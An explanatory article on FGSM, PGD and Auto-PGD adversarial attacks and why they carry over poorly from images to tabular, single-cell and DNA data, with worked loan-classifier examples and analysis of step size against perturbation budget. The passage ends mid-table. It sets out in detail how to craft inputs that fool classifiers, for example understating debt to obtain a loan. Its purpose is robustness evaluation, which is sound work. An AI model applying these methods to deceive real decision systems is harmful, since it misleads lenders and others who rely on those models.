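# Gradient-based attacks on tabular and genomic data: why FGSM and Auto-PGD carry over poorly from images, and how step size and perturbation budget interact

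## Adversarial examples, tables and genomic inputs

A gradient-based adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Three widely used attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and Auto-PGD, came from research on image recognition. Researchers have since run such attacks on tables of loan applicants, measurements of gene activity and DNA sequences, often with disappointing results.

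NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists work on spam filters from 2004 among the early cases of adversarial machine learning. In 2013 two groups independently began to use a model's own gradients to build attacks. Image classifiers became a common target because pixel values are continuous, so gradient methods apply to them directly. Researchers then adapted these methods to tabular data. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers and found 19 gradient-based attacks designed for tabular data, 13 of them reworked from image attacks.

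### From a classifier to an adversarial example

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each of several classes; its prediction is the class with the highest score. Suppose a bank sorts loan applicants into "will repay" and "will default" using three features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: income, debt and years as a customer. One applicant has the record (0.40, 0.50, 0.30). The bank's model computes

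s = −2 × income + 3 × debt − 1 × years

and converts s into a probability of default, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Here s = 0.4 and p is about 0.60, so the model predicts a default. Assume that this is correct.

The loss measures how badly a prediction fits the true class. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that class. For this applicant, the loss is 0.51. A model certain of the right answer would have a loss of 0. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase it.

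The gradient of the loss with respect to the input contains one slope per feature, which is the rate at which the loss rises when that feature increases and the others stay fixed. For this applicant the gradient is (0.80, −1.20, 0.40), so a higher income raises the loss, a lower debt raises it faster, and a longer history with the bank raises it a little. Moving every feature by 0.10 in the direction that raises the loss changes the record to (0.50, 0.40, 0.40). As a result, s falls to −0.2, the loss rises to 0.80, and the model predicts that the applicant will repay.

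In a neural network, unlike in this linear model, the slopes change as the input changes. FGSM computes them once, while PGD and Auto-PGD recompute them after every step.

The altered record is an adversarial example, an input close to the original that the model misclassifies. This definition depends on the true class staying the same, which a small enough change to an image more or less guarantees. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) state the assumption that people will see the same thing in both pictures, so only the classifier can be wrong. In a table, even a small change can alter the true class. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one field, but a bank that then turns the applicant down may well be right. In the invented example, the new prediction is an error only if the applicant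 has misstated the figures, since someone who really had paid off debt might deserve the loan.

FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD work within a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make. The attacker tries to maximise the loss of f(x + δ) against y, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where f is the model, x is the input, y is its true class and δ is the change. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the unbounded problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest δ that changes the prediction.

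### Measuring the size of a change

The double bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Three rules matter for these attacks:

- L∞ is the largest absolute change in any one feature.
- L2 is the straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares and take the root.
- L0 is the number of features that changed, by whatever amount. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same, but the name has stuck.)

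Two different changes to the loan applicant both turn the prediction from default to repayment:

| Change to (income, debt, years) | L∞ | L2 | L0 | s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.10, −0.10, +0.10) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 3 | −0.20 |
| (0, −0.15, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | −0.05 |

An L∞ budget of 0.12 allows the three-feature change but not the change to debt alone. Of these two changes, an L2 budget of 0.16 allows only the one to debt. A value of ε therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm and the number of features. If each of 1,000 features moves by 0.10, the L∞ distance is still 0.10, but the L2 distance is about 3.2.

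An L∞ budget is a natural choice for images because a faint change to every pixel is hard to see. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang et al., 2024) argues that for tables the number of altered features deserves more attention, because a record has comparatively few features and a reader can check each one.

### Columns, scales and categories

A table usually mixes several kinds of column. Numeric columns, such as income, can take any value in a range. Count columns, such as the number of missed payments, hold whole numbers from zero up. Categorical columns, such as housing status, hold one label from a fixed list, often with no natural order.

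Income in euros and years as a customer differ in size by a factor of thousands, so analysts usually rescale numeric columns before training. Min-max scaling computes (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), which puts the training data between 0 and 1. If incomes in the bank's data run from 0 to 100,000 euros, debts from 0 to 50,000 euros and customer histories from 0 to 30 years, the applicant at (0.40, 0.50, 0.30) earns 40,000 euros, owes 25,000 and joined nine years ago. Z-score scaling computes (x − mean) / standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average, and values have no fixed minimum or maximum. The attack works in the scaled units, so an ε of 0.1 lets it change income by up to 10,000 euros under min-max scaling and by up to a tenth of a standard deviation under z-scores.

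Categorical features need different treatment, because coding "renting", "owning" and "living with family" as 1, 2 and 3 would impose an order that does not exist. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest, so renting becomes (1, 0, 0) and owning (0, 1, 0). This can add many columns to a table. Adult, a census dataset used in many studies, has six numeric and eight categorical features, and He and colleagues report in their benchmark that the eight fill 99 columns after one-hot encoding. The encoding also complicates the norms. Changing renting to owning alters one field on the form but two columns in the model's input, so anyone reporting an L0 figure should specify whether it counts fields or columns.

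### Gene expression, genotypes and DNA

A gene expression profile records how active each gene is in a sample. Bulk RNA sequencing measures the average over a population of cells, while single-cell sequencing measures each cell separately, as *Batch-effect correction in single-cell RNA sequencing data using JIVE* explains. Single-cell sequencing produces a large table of counts, with a row for each gene and a column for each cell. Most entries can be zero, because the gene is inactive in that cell or the sequencing missed it. One dataset of blood cells in *Clustering scRNA-seq data with the cross-view collaborative information fusion strategy* covers 16,653 genes in 4,271 cells, and 92.24% of its entries are zeros.

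Analysts seldom feed raw counts straight into a model. Laboratories capture more molecules from some cells than from others, so analysts divide each cell's counts by a size factor, in the simplest case the cell's total count divided by the average total. They then often take a logarithm, after adding a small constant to avoid the logarithm of zero. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber (2023) explain in *Comparison of transformations for single-cell RNA-seq data* that counts of highly expressed genes vary more, so a rise from 0 to 100 matters more than a rise from 1,000 to 1,100. With a constant of 1 and a size factor of 1, the first rise changes the natural logarithm by 4.6 and the second by less than 0.1. Equal steps on the logarithmic scale can therefore correspond to very different changes in the number of molecules.

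Genotype data describe the positions at which people's genomes differ. At most of these positions a person carries two copies of the DNA, one from each parent, and the usual code is the number of copies of the alternative variant, which can be 0, 1 or 2 but nothing in between. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave neural networks a single list of genotype codes, one-hot categories and z-scored continuous measurements for each person. In their analyses of real traits they also multiplied each genotype code by a weight specific to its position. The possible values at a position with weight 0.03 are then 0, 0.03 and 0.06, and a neighbouring position has its own set of three. Neighbouring positions also tend to be inherited together, so their values are correlated.

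*DeepRisk*, a model for predicting common diseases, instead codes each position as two numbers, one for the risk variant and one for the other variant, partly to make missing genotypes easier to handle.

DNA sequences are written with four letters. One-hot encoding, in the order that *iPro-CSAF* uses, turns A into (1, 0, 0, 0), C into (0, 1, 0, 0), G into (0, 0, 1, 0) and T into (0, 0, 0, 1), so a sequence of L letters becomes an L × 4 grid of numbers. The four numbers at each position add up to 1. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) notes that fractions such as (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) can be read as frequencies across many sequences, but a single molecule has exactly one letter at each position.

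Many recent DNA models instead read tokens, which are chunks of sequence that the model looks up in a table of learned vectors. *GENERator* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. Single-nucleotide tokens are one letter each. K-mer tokens, used in DNABERT and the Nucleotide Transformer, are runs of k letters. Byte-pair encoding, used in DNABERT-2, builds tokens of varying length from frequent combinations of letters. The choice affects how many tokens change when one letter does. Early models used overlapping k-mers, according to *DNATokenizer* (2026), so with k = 3 the sequence ACGTAC becomes ACG, CGT, GTA, TAC. Replacing the G with a T changes three of these four tokens, but would change only one single-letter token.

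*GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial DNA sequence in nearly the same way as an adversarial image, as a sequence within distance ε of the original that the model gets wrong. But every position must hold A, C, G or T, so the natural distance is the number of replaced letters, and the smallest change is one letter.

### Access to the model, and the score of an attack

FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD are white-box attacks because they use the model's gradients, so the attacker needs the model itself. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, either its scores or just its final label. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as a network's design but not its weights. Few outsiders have white-box access, but NIST gives the main reason for studying it, which is to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

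The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 loan records correctly and the attack changes 60 of those 90 predictions, robust accuracy is 30%. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which here is 60 out of 90, or 67%. The two figures do not add up to 100% because the success rate excludes the ten records that the model got wrong before the attack.

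Suppose further that 45 of the 60 altered records could not exist, for example because they contain negative debts. Simonetto and colleagues count impossible records as correctly classified because they consider them unusable to an attacker, which raises robust accuracy to 75%. The same attack run can therefore give 30% or 75% depending on the counting rule, so comparing papers requires first checking which rule each one used.

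### Three kinds of failure

"The attack failed" can describe three different events. The loan applicant with 40,000 euros of income, 25,000 euros of debt and nine years at the bank can illustrate all three.

Sometimes the attack does not change the prediction. With an L∞ budget of 0.02, the strongest attack produces (0.42, 0.48, 0.32), for which s is 0.28, still a default. In this linear model, changing every feature by ε lowers s by at most 6ε, so no change within the budget could have succeeded, and the model is robust for this applicant at that ε. If the budget is raised to 0.10 but the attack takes only ten steps of 0.002 each, it returns the same record, because the steps add up to only 0.02. In this case a successful change was available within the budget, but the attack stopped before reaching it.

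The failure of a weak attack is therefore not evidence that a model is robust. A stronger attack or different settings might still find an adversarial example, and one genuine example is enough to prove a weakness. A model's robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on its accuracy under the strongest possible attack. NIST describes a history of published defences that appeared to withstand weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

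An attack can also change the prediction and still produce a useless record. Suppose the applicant's form lists a mortgage of 20,000 euros, card debt of 5,000 and total debt of 25,000. The attack lowers the total to 17,500 but leaves the two parts alone. The model now predicts repayment, but a simple check would reject the form because the sum is wrong. A valid record is one that could exist, with its categories intact, its values in range and the rules between its features satisfied. Lowering the mortgage to 12,500 euros as well would correct the sum. If the attack has also raised the income to 50,000 euros while the occupation field reads "full-time student", the record is possible but conspicuous, and a loan officer may well query it. To show how images differ, He et al. use FGSM to alter a photograph of a sleeping koala and a diabetes record. The two koala images look alike, but the changes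 to the numbers in the medical record are easy to see.

Finally, the attack may be unable to run because the model has no usable gradient. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a decision tree that refuses anyone who owes more than 24,000 euros, and the applicant owes 25,000. Adding or removing one euro does not change the output, so every slope is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. The model is still not robust, because understating the debt by 1,100 euros would get the applicant the loan.

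Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025) observe in *adverSCarial* that most classifiers of single-cell data rely on random forests, support vector machines, XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) or statistical models, while FGSM and PGD target models such as neural networks. Their list is a little too broad here, because support vector machines often do have gradients, and one of the 2013 papers attacked them using those gradients. The tree-based models, however, have no useful gradients for these attacks to follow.

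An attacker who faces such a model can use a black-box method, or can build an adversarial example against a neural network trained on similar data and submit it to the tree. The second approach relies on transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to mislead another. Transfer is a separate issue from whether an image method carries over to tables or DNA. If PGD produces a loan record that fools one bank's neural network, the method has worked on loan data, but the record may still fail against a second bank's model that does not share the first model's weakness.

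## How FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD compute a perturbation

FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD all follow the gradient of the loss uphill while keeping the change within ε. FGSM takes a single step, PGD takes many steps of equal size, and Auto-PGD takes many steps and adjusts their size during the run.

### FGSM: a single step

An earlier attack on neural networks solved a slow optimisation problem for every input, which made it too expensive to use during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a shortcut, which is to treat the loss as if it were linear close to the input. For a small change δ to n features,

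L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for feature i. An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other features do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. In both cases the term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, so the best change is

δ = ε × sign(g)

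where the sign is +1 for a positive slope, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a slope of exactly zero. The predicted gain is ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient, and it tends to grow with the number of inputs.

Suppose the bank adds a fourth feature to its loan model, the time since the applicant last logged in to the bank's website, scaled from 0 to 1. The feature hardly matters, so training gives it a weight of 0.1:

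s = −2 × income + 3 × debt − 1 × years + 0.1 × login gap

An applicant at (0.40, 0.50, 0.30, 0.50) has s = 0.45, a predicted default probability of 0.61 and, if "default" is correct, a loss of 0.49. With ε = 0.10, FGSM produces these changes:

| Feature | Gradient | Change | New value | Resulting fall in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.78 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Debt | −1.17 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
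| Years as customer | 0.39 | +0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Login gap | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The L1 norm of the gradient is 2.38, so the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.24. The actual rise is 0.28, because the loss curves upwards as s falls. The score ends at −0.16, and the model now predicts repayment.

The predicted gain is slightly off, but no other change within this budget would raise the loss more. In a logistic model the loss depends only on s, which is linear in the features, so FGSM is exact for such models, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 on pixels between 0 and 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is only approximate for a neural network, but the same budget still made one network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test set. Random noise of the same size is much less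 effective, because the changes that raise the loss and those that lower it tend to cancel out.

### What the sign discards

The login gap moved as far as debt did, but it contributed only 0.01 of the 0.61 fall in s. Without that change, s would have been −0.15 and the prediction would still have flipped. The sign keeps the direction of each slope and discards its size, so a nearly irrelevant feature moves as far as the most important one. An L∞ budget limits each feature's change separately, so moving the irrelevant features leaves the attacker just as much room to move the others. But anyone who reads the record will find that every field with a nonzero slope has changed.

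Under an L2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length and multiplies it by the step size, so each feature changes in proportion to its gradient. The FGSM change above has an L2 length of 0.20. A gradient step of the same length would change income by 0.107, debt by −0.160, years by 0.053 and the login gap by −0.005. The score would fall by 0.75 instead of 0.61, but the change in debt would exceed the L∞ budget of 0.10.

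Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, describe the sign step as an ordinary gradient step in which every feature has its own step size, inversely proportional to the size of its slope. Because each step size grows as the slope shrinks, sign steps keep their full length near a peak of the loss, where ordinary gradient steps become shorter. Repeated sign steps can therefore jump back and forth across the peak. Tao and colleagues cite simple problems with a single optimum on which sign steps never converge.

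### PGD: repeated steps with projection

PGD applies the sign step repeatedly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the gradient at the current point xₜ, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) For an L∞ budget, projection clips each feature separately. If income started at 0.40 and ε is 0.10, a step to 0.53 becomes 0.50. For an L2 budget, projection shortens the whole change. With an L2 budget of 0.25, a change of (0.30, 0.40) has length 0.50 and becomes (0.15, 0.20), whereas clipping to an L∞ budget of 0.25 would give (0.25, 0.25). Image attacks also clip each pixel to its permitted range, such as 0 to 1.

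With one step, α = ε and no random start, PGD is the same as FGSM. On the loan model, PGD with many steps also reaches the same point as FGSM if the steps add up to at least ε, because the signs of a linear model's slopes never change.

In a neural network they can change. Suppose a network's loss depends on one feature as 1 − 100(x − 0.54)², and the feature's original value is 0.50. The loss starts at 0.84 and peaks at 1 when x = 0.54. The slope at 0.50 is positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.10 moves the feature to 0.60, which overshoots the peak and lowers the loss to 0.64. PGD with α = 0.03 moves to 0.53, where the loss is 0.99. The slope there is still positive, so the next step goes to 0.56, and the one after that returns to 0.53. PGD gets much closer to the peak than FGSM, but with this fixed step it alternates between these two points for the rest of the run.

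Many implementations start the attack at a random point within the budget instead of at the original input, and some repeat it from several such points and keep the best result. To explore the loss of image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were very similar. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

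They also compared PGD with FGSM on networks they had trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. For MNIST they used ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of 0.01. The network classified 95.6% of the digits correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD, and 89.3% when PGD ran for 100 steps from 20 random starts. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and steps of 2, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20. At small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear for the two attacks to find similar points. At large ε, networks trained only on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD.

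### Auto-PGD: a step size that adapts

PGD requires the user to choose the step size α, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD to remove that choice. Croce and Hein criticized PGD because its step size is fixed, it ignores how many iterations remain, and it does not react when the loss stops rising. In Auto-PGD, the user sets only ε and the number of iterations.

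Auto-PGD's step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the L∞ budget. A sign step of that length from anywhere inside the budget moves every feature with a nonzero gradient to or past the edge, and projection puts it on the edge. If the attack starts from the original input, its first iteration therefore gives the same result as FGSM.

Later iterations add momentum, which means that each move includes part of the previous one. The attack first computes an ordinary projected step,

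z = Π(xₜ + α × sign(gₜ))

and then combines it with the last move:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75 × (z − xₜ) + 0.25 × (xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

Throughout the run, the attack stores the point with the highest loss found so far.

In the one-feature example, the budget allows values from 0.40 to 0.60, and the first step goes from 0.50 to 0.60, where the loss is 0.64. The slope there is negative, so z is 0.40. Three quarters of the step from 0.60 to z is −0.15, and one quarter of the previous move is +0.025, which takes the attack to 0.475, where the loss is 0.58. The slope is now positive, so z is 0.60. The attack moves up by 0.094 and momentum pulls it back by 0.031, which takes it to 0.5375, where the loss is 0.999. The large early steps lowered the loss twice, but they covered most of the range and led to a point very close to the peak.

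At certain iterations, called checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the run. The next interval is 19% of the run, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. Croce and Hein round the results up to whole iterations:

| Share of the run | 22% | 41% | 57% | 70% | 80% | 87% | 93% | 99% |
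|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, 100 iterations | 22 | 41 | 57 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 99 |
| Checkpoint, 10 iterations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The step size halves at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

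The 75% rule compares each step only with the one before it, so it can miss a cycle. If the loss runs 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, then drops back to 0.5 and repeats, three of every four steps raise it, which is just enough for the rule to keep the step size. But the highest loss stays at 0.8, so the other condition applies and the step size is halved.

Whenever the attack halves its step size, it restarts from the best point found so far. In the one-feature example with 10 iterations, only one of the first three steps raised the loss, so at the first checkpoint the step size falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the search resumes from 0.5375. The attack therefore explores the whole budget early in a run and refines the best point later.

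This schedule suits a run of 100 iterations better than one of 10, which is a common length in studies of tabular data. With 100 iterations, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss, or the step size is halved at the first checkpoint. With 10, all of the first three steps must raise it, and from the fifth iteration onwards the attack checks after every step, so a single unsuccessful step halves the step size. Torchattacks, a widely used library that defaults to 10 iterations, rounds the intervals between checkpoints down instead of up. This gives the same checkpoints with 100 iterations, but with 10 the attack checks after the second step and every step after that.

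Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 image models. With cross-entropy, the loss used in the loan example, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Its average advantage was small, with robust accuracy averaging 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that most often did best, which used momentum and steps of ε/4. The practical benefit is that users don't have to search for the right step size, which varied from model to model.

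### An alternative loss for overconfident models

Adapting the step size does not help if the gradient is zero. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. When the probability of the true class is very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to 0. In exact arithmetic, the signs of its entries would still give the right direction, but a computer rounds sufficiently small numbers to zero, and then the sign step leaves the input unchanged.

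Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose logits were so large that almost every slope rounded to zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant does not alter any prediction, yet it was enough to make PGD work much better. Their more general solution is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that depends on the gaps between logits:

DLR = −(z_true − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

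Here z_true is the logit of the true class, z_other is the highest logit among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If three classes have logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the class with 5 is correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged but raises the probability of the true class from 0.87 to a value that rounds to 1 in floating-point arithmetic. On the model with the very large logits, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, and a version using DLR reduced it to 41.16%.

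DLR needs at least three classes, but many tabular tasks have only two. The bank's model, for example, has no third-highest logit, and substituting the second-highest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified applicant, so its gradient would be zero. The version of DLR that aims for a particular wrong class needs at least four classes. For a two-class model, an attacker can instead use the plain difference between the two logits, a loss Carlini and Wagner introduced earlier.

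### AutoAttack and current practice

Croce and Hein also combined Auto-PGD with other attacks in a package called AutoAttack. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that changes square patches of an image at random and keeps the changes that help.

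AutoAttack counts a model as robust on an image only if the model withstands all four of its attacks. When Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The conjecture about PGD held up better on the kind of network it was based on, as AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

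Researchers now use FGSM and PGD on image models mostly as baselines and diagnostic tools. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard for measuring robustness but criticises testing at a single ε, because an attack's failure there can be mistaken for robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack at several values of ε. It follows a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which recommends using diverse attacks, adapting them to the defence and verifying that they have converged.

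Researchers also shorten the package to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, cuts the iterations from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images, on the grounds that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early. *Less Is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for dropping attacks. On three robust CIFAR-10 models, the two versions of Auto-PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples. On one of these models, they succeeded on 32.2% of the images, and adding FAB and Square Attack more than quadrupled the number of model evaluations without changing that figure. But on a fourth model, whose defence made the gradients misleading, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Leaving out Square Attack is therefore risky unless the gradients are known to be reliable.

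Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, start Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and then switch to the DLR loss. On one CIFAR-10 model, this left a robust accuracy of 67.67%, compared with 70.28% for cross-entropy alone and 68.23% for DLR alone. Targeting individual wrong classes lowered it to 67.29% but took seven times as long.

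A careful evaluation now usually checks the attack as well as scoring the model. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested an image classifier with random internal states, so they used a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 runs of the model. They also ran PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps to see whether more steps would break the model, and used Square Attack and adversarial examples made on another network to detect misleading gradients. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares gradient attacks under a common limit on model evaluations, reports implementation problems that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all.

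### Assumptions the three attacks share

FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD all need a gradient that points towards higher loss, which even some neural networks lack. One of the defences Croce and Hein tested was a network whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes. Its robust accuracy was 32.34% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, but 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 8.0% on a smaller sample when Square Attack had more attempts. Square Attack is harder to use as a safeguard on tables or DNA sequences, because its square patches assume inputs laid out like an image.

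The derivation of the sign step also assumes that features are continuous and can change independently. It maximises each term of the sum separately, which is valid only if changing one feature does not restrict another. A loan form that lists total debt and its components breaks this assumption, and so does a one-hot category, where one column can rise to 1 only if another falls to 0. Projection does not repair records that violate these constraints, because it only limits their distance from the original. Simonetto and colleagues kept Auto-PGD's momentum and step halving in their tabular attack but added a repair step after each iteration.

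The L∞ versions apply one ε to every feature, so they treat equal changes in the scaled units as equally acceptable. The Auto-PGD code in Torchattacks also builds in a fixed scale, since it takes a batch of images and clips all values to the range from 0 to 1. If someone reshapes a z-scored table to fit, an income one standard deviation below average has a value of −1, which the code raises to 0. With ε set to 0.10, that change is ten times the budget, and any altered prediction may come from the clipping instead of the attack.

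## How step size and perturbation budget interact

A PGD run has three settings: the budget ε, the step size α and the number of steps T. The budget limits how far a feature may end up from its original value, while α and T together limit how far the attack can move it. If the steps are too short, the attack never reaches some of the changes that the budget allows, and if they are too long, it jumps over the best ones. Either error makes the model look more robust than it is.

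### Total travel

Suppose the signs of the slopes stay the same for the whole run, as they do in the bank's linear model. A feature that starts at its original value then advances by α at each step until projection stops it at the edge of the budget, so after T steps it has moved by

min(ε, αT)

The total travel αT is the farthest that T steps of size α could move a feature if there were no budget. With ε = 0.10 and ten steps of 0.02, the total travel is 0.20. The applicant's income rises from 0.40 to 0.50 in the first five steps, which uses up the budget, so the other five change nothing. Ten steps of 0.002 can move the income by only 0.02, which leaves most of the budget unused.

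When αT is smaller than ε, the stated budget does not affect the result, whatever the shape of the loss. No feature can move further than αT from its original value, so projection never changes anything, and the attack returns the same records as it would with a budget of αT. If αT is 0.02, an evaluation with a stated ε of 0.10 has tested the model only at 0.02, and raising ε to 0.50 would not change any prediction. In a plot of accuracy against ε, the curve falls until ε reaches αT and then stays flat, which looks like robustness to large perturbations.

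If the step sizes add up to exactly ε, a feature can reach the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. Each backward step leaves the feature another 2α short, because it undoes α of progress and uses up a step that could have added α. With ten steps of ε/10, a feature that moves backward twice ends at 0.6ε. L2 attacks have the same limit, since T steps of length α cannot move a record more than αT from its starting point.

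### Starting from a random point

A random start can double the distance a feature has to move. Suppose again that ε is 0.10, the income on the applicant's form is 0.40, and the most damaging income is 0.50. If the random start puts income at 0.30, it has to move 0.20, or 2ε. Ten steps of 0.01 would reach 0.50 from the original value, but from 0.30 they only bring income back to 0.40.

The average shortfall is smaller. If the starting values are spread evenly between −ε and +ε and the total travel is ε, half of the features reach the edge in the direction that raises the loss, and the average feature ends 0.75ε from its original value in that direction. In a linear model, the attack therefore achieves about three quarters of the possible change in the score. Restarting from several random points helps a little, but a total travel of 2ε removes the shortfall.

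A random start can also hide the fact that the steps are too short in total to use the budget. With ε = 0.30 and a total travel of 0.10, only features that start within 0.10 of the edge in the useful direction reach it. That is about one feature in six, so in a record with dozens of features the largest change will almost certainly be 0.30. Someone who checks only the L∞ size of each change would conclude that the attack had used its full budget. But the average movement in the useful direction is only about 0.09, slightly less than the 0.10 that the same steps would have achieved from the original record.

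### Steps that are too long

With a step size of 2ε or more, every step of plain PGD leaves each feature at +ε or −ε, as Auto-PGD's first step does. The attack therefore tests only the corners of the perturbation budget and cannot find a peak in the loss between them.

The one-feature example used for PGD shows this too, here with a flatter peak. The loss is 1 − 50(x − 0.54)², the original value is 0.50 and ε is 0.10. The loss starts at 0.92 and peaks at 1 when x = 0.54. Ten PGD steps from the original value give these results:

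| Step size | Total travel | Path of the feature | Final loss | Highest loss after any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | climbs to 0.51 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| 0.006 | 0.06 | climbs, then alternates between 0.542 and 0.536 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | 0.30 | alternates between 0.53 and 0.56 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| 0.10 (ε) | 1.00 | alternates between 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 0.20 (2ε) | 2.00 | alternates between 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.820 |

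With a step of 0.10 and an even number of steps, the attack returns the original record unchanged. With a step of 0.20, it returns a record on which the model performs far better than on the original. Keeping the best point of the run instead of the last prevents the worst of these results, but it cannot find a peak in the loss that the run never came near.

Ten steps of 0.006 cover less than ε, and this step size does best here only because the peak is close. If the loss had kept rising up to 0.60, the attack would have stopped short at 0.56.

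The step size α must therefore be large enough for αT to cover the budget, but small enough for the attack to settle near a peak, since a fixed step can leave the feature as much as α away from it. With a random start, α must be at least ε/5 to cover the full width of the budget in ten steps, but it can be as small as ε/50 with 100 steps. Adding steps is the only way to increase both reach and precision, and it takes more computing time.

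A long step weakens the attack more when the loss curves strongly inside the budget. Where the loss is close to linear, the values that raise it most lie at a corner of the budget, and even a step that is far too long reaches that corner.

### Rules for choosing the step size

Researchers rarely derive α from these considerations. Most use a rule of thumb, and the rules differ widely in how much travel they provide:

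| Rule for α | α with 10 steps | Total travel | α with 100 steps | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/T | 0.10ε | ε | 0.01ε | ε |
| 2.5ε/T | 0.25ε | 2.5ε | 0.025ε | 2.5ε |
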